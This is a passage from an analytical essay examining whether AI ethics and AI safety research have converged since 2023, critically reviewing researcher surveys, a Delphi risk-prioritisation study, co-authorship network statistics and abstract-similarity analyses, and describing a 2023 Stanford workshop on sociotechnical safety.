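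So far the panel has not replaced what the safety report dropped. Its seven sections on particular domains fill about 18 pages. Environmental damage, which had about 11 pages to itself in the 2025 safety report, shares three with security and other subjects. In the panel's overview of the evidence, the right to non-discrimination gets two sentences, while a box on AI's capabilities in cyberattacks runs to more than a page. A preliminary report is bound to be brief, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. For now, the most recent detailed international review of the evidence on bias in general-purpose AI is the safety report of January 2025.

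## Do researchers on the two sides worry about the same things?

Survey respondents answer individually, unlike the members of the UN panel, and some surveys make them choose between risks. Since 2023, large majorities of AI researchers have said in surveys that they worry about harms both fields study. This is limited evidence that AI ethics and AI safety researchers agree, because most of the figures combine all respondents and a person can worry about a risk without ranking it first.

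### What AI researchers worry about

The best baseline comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023, about half a year after the pause letter, it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It had invited about 20,000, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly one in seven replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports how 1,345 of the respondents rated eleven scenarios by how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years.

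AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 10% replied. Removing people invited by mistake left the 1,580 respondents mentioned in the title of AI Impacts' announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table gives the share who thought each scenario deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

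| Scenario | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| AI helps to manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI makes economic inequality worse | 71% | 69–72% |

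This list includes engineered viruses, a standard subject in AI safety, inequality, a standard subject in AI ethics, and manipulation, which worries people in both fields. But it leaves out the subjects most closely associated with each field. In December 2024, only 46% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals, and 43% about AI causing a catastrophe. Biased AI systems that worsen injustice, one of the eleven scenarios in 2023, also fell outside the top five, with a share between 30% and 71%. Respondents therefore shared the most concern about subjects the two fields had argued over least.

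Respondents may also have meant different things by "concern". As *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges, a scenario might worry someone because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or for both reasons. One researcher may think deepfakes are certain to spread but society will cope, while another thinks an engineered virus is improbable but would kill millions. Both could tick "substantial concern". In 2023 the two fields disagreed mainly about how to weigh a likely harm against a much worse but less likely one, and answers to this question can't reveal that disagreement.

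AI Impacts also asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered this version. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared their answers with those of language models. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers, the estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. The median therefore describes the group poorly, because some researchers thought the outcome impossible and others thought it more likely than not.

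Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued in Scientific American that asking the question this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts has defended its methods in an *FAQ*, where Grace blames the survey's weaker reputation on various misunderstandings and perhaps her team's own brief descriptions. Dietterich's worry is reasonable, since few people would volunteer a probability of extinction unasked. But asking affects how prominent the risk seems more than whether the estimates are sincere. The wording may also explain why respondents gave extinction a sizeable probability while fewer than half were very concerned about a catastrophe. The concern question covered thirty years and the extinction question had no time limit, so a researcher who expects the danger to come late in the century could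 consistently answer "a little concern" to the first and "10%" to the second.

### How a pooled majority can hide opposite views

Suppose a survey asks 100 researchers, half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, whether discrimination and loss of control each deserve substantial concern. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented example | Concerned about discrimination | Concerned about loss of control |
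|---|---|---|
| 50 AI ethics researchers | 45 (90%) | 25 (50%) |
| 50 AI safety researchers | 25 (50%) | 45 (90%) |
| All 100 | 70 (70%) | 70 (70%) |

The two groups rank the concerns in opposite order, although 70% of researchers overall endorse each one. At most 50 of the 100 researchers can hold both concerns, because only 25 people in each group endorse its less popular concern.

The totals would be the same if the groups did not differ at all and 35 people in each endorsed each concern. If the groups started out as they are in the table and converged completely over three years, the survey result would be 70% for each concern both times. The divide could therefore have narrowed, widened or stayed the same while the majority remained stable.

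Another problem with the AI Impacts surveys is that most respondents probably belong to neither field. The six venues for the 2024 survey included NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, but neither FAccT nor AIES. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, where a good deal of AI safety work takes place, because those companies now publish less at such venues. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, with 50 from each field, 630 of the other 900 might be concerned about discrimination. The overall figure would then be 63% if nobody in the two fields shared that concern and 73% if everybody did, so even a complete change of mind among the specialists would move the result by only ten points.

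### Concern, priority and money

The order changes when researchers have to choose one main concern. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. The survey used a different sample and method from AI Impacts, so the two results don't contradict each other. A person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. But 3% of 4,000 is about 120 people, and if most of them worked in AI safety, the result would be compatible with a deep difference between the fields.

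Cybernews, an online publication, asked 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI what the main danger would be over the next ten years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* says the poll ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reported that malicious use came first with 37.9%, followed by structural effects, such as the concentration of power and economic upheaval, with 28.2%. Alignment ranked below both, although more than four in ten respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more.

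There were only 103 respondents, and the gap between first and second place was ten people. The categories also combined concerns from both fields. "Malicious use" included disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, so someone from AI ethics who feared for elections and someone from AI safety who feared a pandemic would have given the same answer, even though they would have spent the money differently.

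A larger study of specialists, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave respondents a longer list of 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and dangerous capabilities. MIT researchers assembled 272 experts from 37 countries, including AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The three rounds took place in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

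Every expert picked the three risks that most concerned them for 2025–2030:

| Risk | Share of experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have received 12.5%. The leading risk received about twice that, but nearly three-quarters of the experts still left it out. The AI Impacts surveys found majorities of 70% or more, and much of the difference probably comes from the question format. Respondents to those surveys could tick "substantial concern" for every scenario, whereas an expert with three choices had to leave out 21 risks.

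The same experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Each expert gave these ratings only for risks in their area of expertise, so the result doesn't establish agreement across subjects. The ratings for discrimination and for weapons came from partly different people, and specialists may overestimate the importance of their own subject. The risk of overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top concerns, but twentieth by severity, which only those with relevant expertise rated.

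The definition of catastrophe also helped, because it covered not only a million deaths but also losses of more than 100 billion US dollars, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. Many concerns from AI ethics can be catastrophic by that definition. Assuming affordable countermeasures, the experts still put five risks above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality as well as weapons and dangerous capabilities. These five are better evidence for common ground than the 18, because they show that subjects from both fields are among the hardest risks to reduce. They still don't show that members of either field would put the other's subjects first.

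People are more divided on policy. In December 2024, 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety. The same sample shared a worry about deepfakes but split almost evenly on which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

Even the 72% is weak evidence of how researchers would divide a budget, because respondents could choose "more" without choosing less of anything else. To compare the two fields' funding priorities, a survey would have to ask ethics and safety researchers to divide the same fixed sum between, say, discrimination and loss of control. Researchers may also want to fund subjects they don't work on. A specialist in privacy law, for example, may think engineered viruses are the greater danger but reasonably leave them to biologists.

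### Comparisons between groups

Some research divides its respondents by their knowledge of AI safety rather than into ethics and safety camps. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed AI experts on how well they knew the field's main ideas. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He found that many highly skilled machine-learning researchers had encountered few of these ideas, and that those who knew least about them were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk.

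Field thinks this lack of familiarity significantly influences how people assess the risk. If he is right, more contact with AI safety research could bring sceptics closer to its views. But the causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature than people who think the worry is silly. Lack of exposure also doesn't explain every sceptic's position. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors knew the philosophy behind the pause letter well enough to name it and reject it.

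Field also describes two camps, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises. One sees AI as a controllable tool and gives catastrophe a low probability, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives catastrophe a high one. Bristow and colleagues had noticed a similar difference between ethics and alignment researchers, but the camps aren't the same as the two fields. Someone can reject the central worry of AI safety without taking up that of AI ethics. Yann LeCun, for example, puts the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero, but he made his name in machine learning, not in research on discrimination.

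Later interviews found that company and university researchers differed in their expectations. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research, in which AI systems improve AI, among the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

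The 25 interviewees were a selected group whom the interviewers asked specifically about this subject, so 20 out of 25 can't be compared with the percentages from the large surveys. But the interviews give a reason to be careful about attributing a disagreement to which field researchers are in, ethics or safety. If a survey found that people at FAccT feared loss of control less than people in AI safety, part of the gap might come from who employs them, because company researchers see unreleased models and have a financial interest in believing in them.

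### Change since 2023

The two AI Impacts surveys are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. AI Impacts repeats most of its questions from one survey to the next, and the figures for both years cover the same thirty-year period and the same two levels of concern. Between October 2023 and December 2024, concern about false information fell by three points and concern about manipulation fell by two. Concern about the other three scenarios in the table changed by at most four points, and the ranking of the five scenarios hardly changed.

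Over the same period, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. This is thin evidence that worry about extinction went up while worry about misinformation went down, a pattern that supporters of the distraction argument could point to. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, a fairly small shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. Only about one in seven invited researchers replied in 2023 and one in ten in 2024, so a change in who chose to answer could also account for movements of this size.

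Neither survey's date is ideal for judging the divide. The first survey took place after both the quarrel and Lazar and Nelson's essay. The second was 21 months old when its results came out, so it can't reflect anything researchers learned in 2025 or 2026. The Cybernews poll is much more recent, but it has no earlier round, and it took place soon after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and warned of human extinction.

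Combining different surveys into a trend is risky because the choice of respondents can affect the results more than the year does. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed people who work with AI and, like earlier surveys, found that inaccurate information was among the most pressing concerns. But only 33% of these practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts the Pew Research Center surveyed for a 2025 report. Because the two surveys asked different kinds of people, this gap does not show that experts lost faith in AI within a year or so.

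One series of survey results goes back further, though the wording may have varied between surveys. In 2016, 47% of AI researchers thought AI safety should have a higher priority than it did. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68%, describing AI safety broadly as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. The share who wanted more safety research in December 2024 was only slightly higher, at 72%. Most of the growth in support for AI safety among AI researchers therefore came before the quarrel began, and before anyone proposed the sociotechnical approach as a way to end it.

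## Do the two fields write together and engage with each other's work?

Two studies have examined publications from both fields, which show whom researchers work with and whose arguments they answer. Roytburg and Miller found that researchers mostly write with people from their own field, though the figures on collaboration are harder to interpret than they look. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the abstracts of safety and ethics papers have grown more alike, but that very few papers discuss the other field. Only the finding about abstracts concerns change over time.

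### How the co-authorship study sorted papers

In a December 2025 preprint, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, and five cover natural language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

They drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "labor rights". At least one keyword matched 11,831 papers, but many of these had little to do with either field. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 41% of the papers they should have left out. The ethics keywords did worse, at 80% and 56%. So they used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check from each matching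 paper's title and abstract whether its main topic was AI ethics or AI safety. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

This second filter seems to have worked well. Two people independently checked a sample of 120 of the model's decisions. Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.925 between the two people, and 0.91 and 0.94 between the model and each of them.

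The labels that divide the papers into fields are weaker, because Roytburg and Miller went back to keywords to assign them. They labelled a paper "pure" safety if it matched only safety keywords, "pure" ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both. But the safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability". A study of whether hospital software treats women fairly could be labelled mixed because its abstract mentions validation, and a paper about explaining loan refusals could be labelled pure safety. The language model had also assigned each paper to a field, which would probably have been a better label.

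Authors got their labels from their papers in the same way:

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,442 papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All 20,690 authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| 4,564 authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

The study of collaboration uses only the authors in the last row, and 51% of them were mixed, meaning they had written papers with keywords from both fields. Authors with more papers have more chances to be mixed. If authors chose their subjects at random from these papers, about 59% of those with two papers and about 81% of those with three would be mixed, so real authors specialise more than chance would predict. Still, 51% is surprisingly high for two fields that supposedly have little to do with each other.

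The choice of conferences may explain part of it. About a third of the papers came from the language conferences and only about a fifth from FAccT and AIES. An engineer who measures stereotypes in language models can easily move on to jailbreaking the same models, and would then count as mixed without having had any contact with either side of the 2023 dispute.

### What homophily measures

Homophily is the share of links in a collaboration network that join members of the same group. Here, two authors are linked if they have written a paper together. The invented example below has six authors and six joint papers. Ana, Ben and Carl work mainly on safety, and Dina, Eve and Farid work mainly on ethics.

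| Authors of the paper | Subject | Link, if everyone belongs to one side | Link, if some authors are "mixed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Reward hacking | Safety–safety | Safety–safety |
| Ana and Carl | Loss of control | Safety–safety | Safety–mixed |
| Ben and Carl | Deceptive models | Safety–safety | Safety–mixed |
| Dina and Eve | Biased lending | Ethics–ethics | Mixed–ethics |
| Dina and Farid | Facial recognition | Ethics–ethics | Mixed–ethics |
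| Carl and Dina | Jailbreaks and stereotypes | Safety–ethics | Mixed–mixed |

If each researcher belongs to only one field, five of the six links stay within a field, so homophily is 83%. Safety researchers have four links, three of them to each other, so their figure is 75%. Ethics researchers have three, two of them to each other, so theirs is 67%. The overall figure is higher than both because the one cross-field link counts against each field separately but only once in the total. Roytburg and Miller report similar figures for the real network: 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

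The last column shows how much the result depends on the mixed label. Carl and Dina become mixed because each has written about both subjects, and only one link in six still joins two people from the same single field. No link can join a safety-only author to an ethics-only author, because anyone who writes a paper with a safety-only author has at least one safety paper.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But by their definitions, such authors could have no cross-field links, so the figure would be 100% if only they were counted. The published percentages are consistent if the count assigned every author to one field, including the mixed authors. For every 100 cross-field links, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, would be within a single field.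 Most likely, then, about five in six collaborations are between people who lean towards the same field, many of whom have also published in the other.

That is still well above chance, since two sides of equal size would have a homophily of about 50% if people chose their co-authors at random. But the labels exaggerate the separation, because a joint paper adds the same keywords to each co-author's record. Roytburg and Miller tested the result by shuffling the labels among researchers. Shuffling removes both this shared-keyword effect and any real preference for one's own field, so the test can't show how much each contributes. Measuring another pair of neighbouring subjects, such as machine translation and question answering, would show whether 83% is unusual or normal for specialised fields.

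Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that share an author. Homophily was 71.2% overall but 46.5% for safety papers, so less than half of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers. They attribute this to a small number of "bridge" authors. Prolific authors do account for part of it, since removing the 400 best-connected papers raised the safety figure to 62.0%. But if 51% of established authors have worked with both vocabularies, moving between the subjects is fairly common. It may be rarer for people who identify with one field to seek out people who identify with the other, and keywords don't measure that.

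### How far apart the authors are

Researchers who have never written together may still share a co-author. In the invented network, Ana can reach Eve in three steps, through Carl and then Dina. Every route between the two fields uses the link between Carl and Dina, so if either left, the fields would have no connection.

Roytburg and Miller looked for people like Carl and Dina in the real network. They found the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors, and counted how many ran through the authors with the most co-authors. The top 1%, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the paths. They concluded that exchange between the fields depends on a few individuals and is "exceedingly fragile".

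The study's two comparison networks give a different impression. The first keeps every collaboration but randomly reassigns the "safety" and "ethics" labels, which makes the labels meaningless. The second keeps each author's number of co-authors but randomizes who those co-authors are.

| Share of cross-field shortest paths | Real network | Shuffled labels | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
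| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Even with meaningless labels, the top 1% were on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore comes from very prolific authors, who shorten the route between any two groups of researchers. The division between safety and ethics adds about five percentage points.

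The evidence that the network is fragile has a similar problem. Roytburg and Miller point out that the paths through the top 1% vanish once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. This has to happen, because those 100 include the top 1%, and it also happens in both comparison networks. When they removed 200 authors, the share of paths through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network and by 39 with shuffled labels. Losing its best-connected authors would hurt the network, but no more than if the labels were random.

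The last measure is how many pairs of authors can reach each other within a given number of steps. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field were connected, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random. The difference is statistically significant, and it is the clearest sign in the study that the boundary between the fields makes people harder to reach. The appendix to the preprint also gives figures for pairs within each field:

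| Connected within | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within three co-authorship steps, an ethics author and a safety author are less likely to be connected than two authors from the same field. Within five, however, two ethics authors are less likely to be connected than an ethics author and a safety author. Roytburg and Miller's comparison doesn't show this because they compare the cross-field figure with the average for the two fields. Ethics authors seem to be scattered across many small groups, while safety authors form a denser network that is easier to reach from anywhere. By seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average is no longer significant. The separation mostly affects who works together directly and who shares a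 co-author.

The study also leaves out journals, companies' technical reports and preprints, and so a large part of AI safety research. Including this work could make the fields look either more or less separate, because a laboratory's preprints may have only its own staff as authors, while policy reports may have authors from both fields. The study also limited the network to people with at least two papers, which removed 78% of authors. This would exclude a doctoral student whose first paper, in 2024, had co-authors from both fields, even though new researchers may be the most likely to work across the divide.

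### Abstracts that grew more alike

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, of which 383 came from their earlier review and 1,397 from laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. The ethics papers date from 2018 to July 2025, and the safety collection also ends in July 2025.

In the March 2026 version, they measured how similar the two sets of abstracts were each year. A language model turned each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions, adding up the results and dividing by the product of the two lists' geometric lengths. Its maximum is 1, when the two lists point in the same direction.

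Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers that have no simple meaning, but two are enough to illustrate the calculation. Suppose the first number represents how much an abstract is about people and the second how much it is about algorithms. If the average ethics abstract is (4, 3) and an early safety abstract is (0, 5), both have length 5 and their similarity is (4×0 + 3×5) / (5×5) = 0.6. A later safety abstract at (3, 4), also of length 5, would have a similarity to the average ethics abstract of (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96.

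Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields became more similar over the years. To see which field had moved, they compared each year's safety papers with the average of all ethics papers from the whole period, and each year's ethics papers with the equivalent average for safety. Safety papers moved towards ethics more than ethics papers moved towards safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh present this as a possible convergence and warn that AI writing tools may be responsible for some of the recent increase in similarity, because they make scientific prose more uniform.

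How they assembled the safety papers could also explain some of the increase. Their earlier review stops in November 2023, so all later safety papers come from the newer part of the collection. The organisations in that part include the Centre for the Governance of AI, RAND and Britain's AI Security Institute, which did not exist before 2023. A paper on how to regulate AI companies reads more like a FAccT paper than a study of noisy sensor data does. If governance papers made up a growing share of the safety collection, the average safety abstract would move towards ethics even if no researcher had changed subject.

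Both doubts can be tested. Measuring the same laboratories every year would keep the mix of sources constant. To check the effect of writing tools, researchers could compare the ethics abstracts with abstracts from an unrelated part of computer science, such as database design. If the database abstracts had also moved closer to ethics, the cause would probably be style.

The authors' reading of the papers is better evidence of what the fields have in common. One of them went through all the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three categories from a list of 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks. Because only one person did the coding, there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. Seven kinds of risk turned up in both fields:

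- models that people can't interpret or explain
- badly specified requirements for a system
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- a lack of openness about data
- changes in data that make a model fail
- malicious use

Most of these can't show a change since 2023, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give no dates for them. Malicious use is an exception. They found that ethics papers covered it only briefly, and mainly from 2024 onwards, in work on deepfake impersonation, jailbreaking and cyberattacks. Ethics researchers therefore took up this subject from safety about a year after the quarrel.

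They also list what the fields still don't share. Ethics researchers often design systems together with the people those systems will affect, which safety researchers almost never do. Of the two groups, only safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Safety papers also lack methods for understanding and reducing bias. So if safety abstracts did move towards ethics, it may be because safety researchers wrote more about users, institutions and regulation, and probably not because they had started working on discrimination, the largest subject in the ethics papers.

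### Papers that don't mention the other field

Studying the same risk as another field is different from responding to that field's arguments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which researchers can deal with the tension between ethics and safety:

| Mode | What researchers do | The danger |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Personal attacks drive away newcomers and people with mixed views |
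| Disengagement | Avoid the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality | Stereotypes about the other side go unchallenged |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Share conferences or reports but keep to separate subjects | Problems that belong to both fields get lost between them |
| Critical bridging | State the disagreements openly and work together where they can | Compromise can weaken both sides' demands |

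They prefer critical bridging but see some value in the other modes. Confrontation can reveal whose evidence counts and who has the power to decide, and coexistence keeps both groups visible. The *International AI Safety Report* could be an example of coexistence if its specialists in bias and in weapons wrote their sections without discussing how the subjects relate. The UN panel comes closer to critical bridging when it argues that neglecting smaller languages also weakens safeguards against misuse.

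In a later version of their paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify papers by their text, scoring each from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. A paper that never addresses the other field as a field scores 1, and one that is mainly about the relationship between them scores 4. Integration measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper that stays within one field or treats the other only as an opponent scores 1, and one with a genuinely joint definition, method or proposal scores 4. A polemic against the other field can therefore score high on engagement but only 1 on integration.

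Of the roughly 3,550 papers in the collection, 95.4% were disengaged and 59 were examples of critical bridging. That leaves about 100 for confrontation and coexistence combined, so fewer than 3% of the papers were confrontational. The quarrel of 2023 barely appears in the fields' research papers, perhaps because researchers argued mostly in open letters, interviews and social media posts, which the collection does not include.

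The 95.4% is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the disagreement, but the scoring detects only silence. An engineer who writes about a circuit inside a language model and never mentions AI ethics is probably not refusing to deal with the disagreement. The scoring model was also instructed not to count use of the other field's topics or methods as engagement, so an ethics paper on jailbreaking gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses AI safety as a field. Most papers in any specialism don't discuss its relations with a neighbouring one, so it is hard to know whether 95.4% is high without a figure for another pair of fields.

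The 59 bridging papers are more informative, because a paper had to do something unusual to qualify. But with so few papers, a few mistakes would matter. If the language model had wrongly put just 1% of all the papers in this group, about 35 of the 59 would be errors. The scoring also depends on fine distinctions, such as whether a paper "argues" that two concerns are connected or only shows that a technical fault leads to discrimination.

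Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately exclude the framing of "sociotechnical AI safety" from their analysis, which is the study's biggest limitation for judging whether sociotechnical work narrowed the divide. They call it a natural candidate for bridging the fields, but say it is unclear what the term means in practice and how the work differs from other AI safety research. Some sociotechnical papers are probably in the data anyway, since Rauh and her colleagues presented their survey of safety tests at AIES. But because the study doesn't treat such work as a category, it can't show whether sociotechnical papers bridge the fields more often than others.

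### Why both findings can be true

The two findings are compatible because researchers can take up a subject from the other field, as with jailbreaking, without working with anyone in it. A safety laboratory can assign its own staff to study how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. To write with someone from FAccT, the same staff would have to find a person they trust, agree on what counts as evidence and choose a conference that helps both careers.

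The evidence here doesn't show whether collaboration became more common after 2023. The abstracts did become more similar, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe an increase over several years and don't identify 2023 as a turning point. If the increase began before the sociotechnical proposal, something else must explain at least the early part.

### How to test for change after 2023

Roytburg and Miller published their study in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. With that version they released their code and data, so other researchers could now run the comparison that the pooled network doesn't allow. The yearly numbers of papers look large enough:

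| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 510 | 667 | 938 | 1,181 | 1,871 | 1,275 |

The 2025 figure is low because it doesn't include papers from NeurIPS and ICML. A fair comparison would add them or leave both conferences out of every year. Otherwise, an apparent change in collaboration might only reflect a different mix of conferences.

The next step would be to label authors by their earlier work. In the 2024 network, each author's field would depend on their papers from 2022 and 2023. Joint papers would then no longer make their authors look alike, and we could see when a safety-only author and an ethics-only author first write together. The existing data would support this method only from 2022 onward, which gives just one full year before the quarrel. Adding papers from 2018 and 2019 would extend that baseline to three years. Authors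 with no earlier papers would need a separate count so that the results don't leave them out.

Each year's homophily also needs a correction for the sizes of the two groups. Suppose it is 83% in both 2022 and 2025. If the fields were the same size in 2022, chance would produce 50%. If safety had grown to about 72% of authors by 2025, chance would produce 60%, because most possible partners would work on safety. One correction, used in Cohen's kappa, is to subtract the chance figure from the observed one and divide by the largest possible excess over chance. The result is (83 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.66 for 2022 and (83 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.58 for 2025. Collaboration across the fields would have increased relative to the opportunities for it, even though the raw percentage stayed the same.

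A fall in the corrected figure after 2023 would be evidence of narrowing only if it went beyond the earlier trend. Many papers from 2023 were already under way when the quarrel began, so the clearest comparison would be between 2020–2022 and 2024–2025. Repeating the calculation for another pair of subjects at the same conferences would show whether collaboration had increased generally, for example because papers now have more authors.

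Researchers could look for an effect of sociotechnical work by removing the papers that take this approach and repeating the calculation. If the narrowing disappeared, the new cross-field links would lie mainly in those papers. That wouldn't prove that the approach brought people together, because researchers who already wanted to work across the fields might have chosen it for that reason. Tracing when each pair of researchers first met or wrote together would help show whether their connection came before their sociotechnical work.

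A yearly count of the four modes would be simpler, because every paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored has a publication date, but the 59 bridging papers average only about seven a year over roughly eight years. A rise from five in one year to ten in another could easily be chance, and if the total number of papers had also doubled, the bridging share would not have changed.

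## Is sociotechnical safety a joint field or safety research borrowing from ethics?

So far, sociotechnical safety research looks more like safety research borrowing from ethics than a joint field, though workshops and conferences provide some evidence of a joint field. Supporters believe that people from AI ethics and AI safety choose problems together. Critics think safety researchers have borrowed bias, trust and social harm as subjects while keeping their own methods, colleagues and funders, and have ignored questions about power. Neither of the two publication studies counted sociotechnical safety papers separately, so the studies can't show who writes these papers or which field's questions they address.

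### The Stanford workshop

Seth Lazar's laboratory at the Australian National University and two Stanford centres, one for ethics and one for AI, hosted the 2023 workshop at Stanford. Several talks used ideas from both fields. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT used a standard AI safety argument to argue for including more people. A system that pursues an incomplete measure of what people want may sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out. If only a company's engineers choose the measure, it will probably leave out things that matter to everyone else, so wider participation makes the system safer as well as fairer.

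An American healthcare model shows how closely safety and ethics concerns can be connected. Its developers wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care, and they used the cost of each patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. A safety researcher would call this a badly chosen objective, an ethics researcher would call it discrimination, and both would be right. To fix it, the developers needed to know who gets less care in the United States. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that the developers were already worried about bias and still missed the problem.

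Shalaleh Rismani, then at the Mila institute in Quebec, recommended a safety engineering method called System Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then work back to the conditions that could lead to them. These losses can include both an unfair refusal of medical care and the theft of a dangerous recipe. Rismani later became a core writer of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which gave the method an advocate there, though there is no evidence that the workshop led to her appointment.

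Critics of AI safety also spoke at the workshop. Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, opened it by describing the field's close ties to effective altruism and related movements. She argued that shared beliefs had made the field unusually good at growing and spreading information, but Hadfield-Menell pointed out that such a like-minded community may shut outsiders out of the discussion. Other speakers raised subjects that AI safety had largely neglected, such as the environmental harm from making computer hardware and the role of community advocacy groups.

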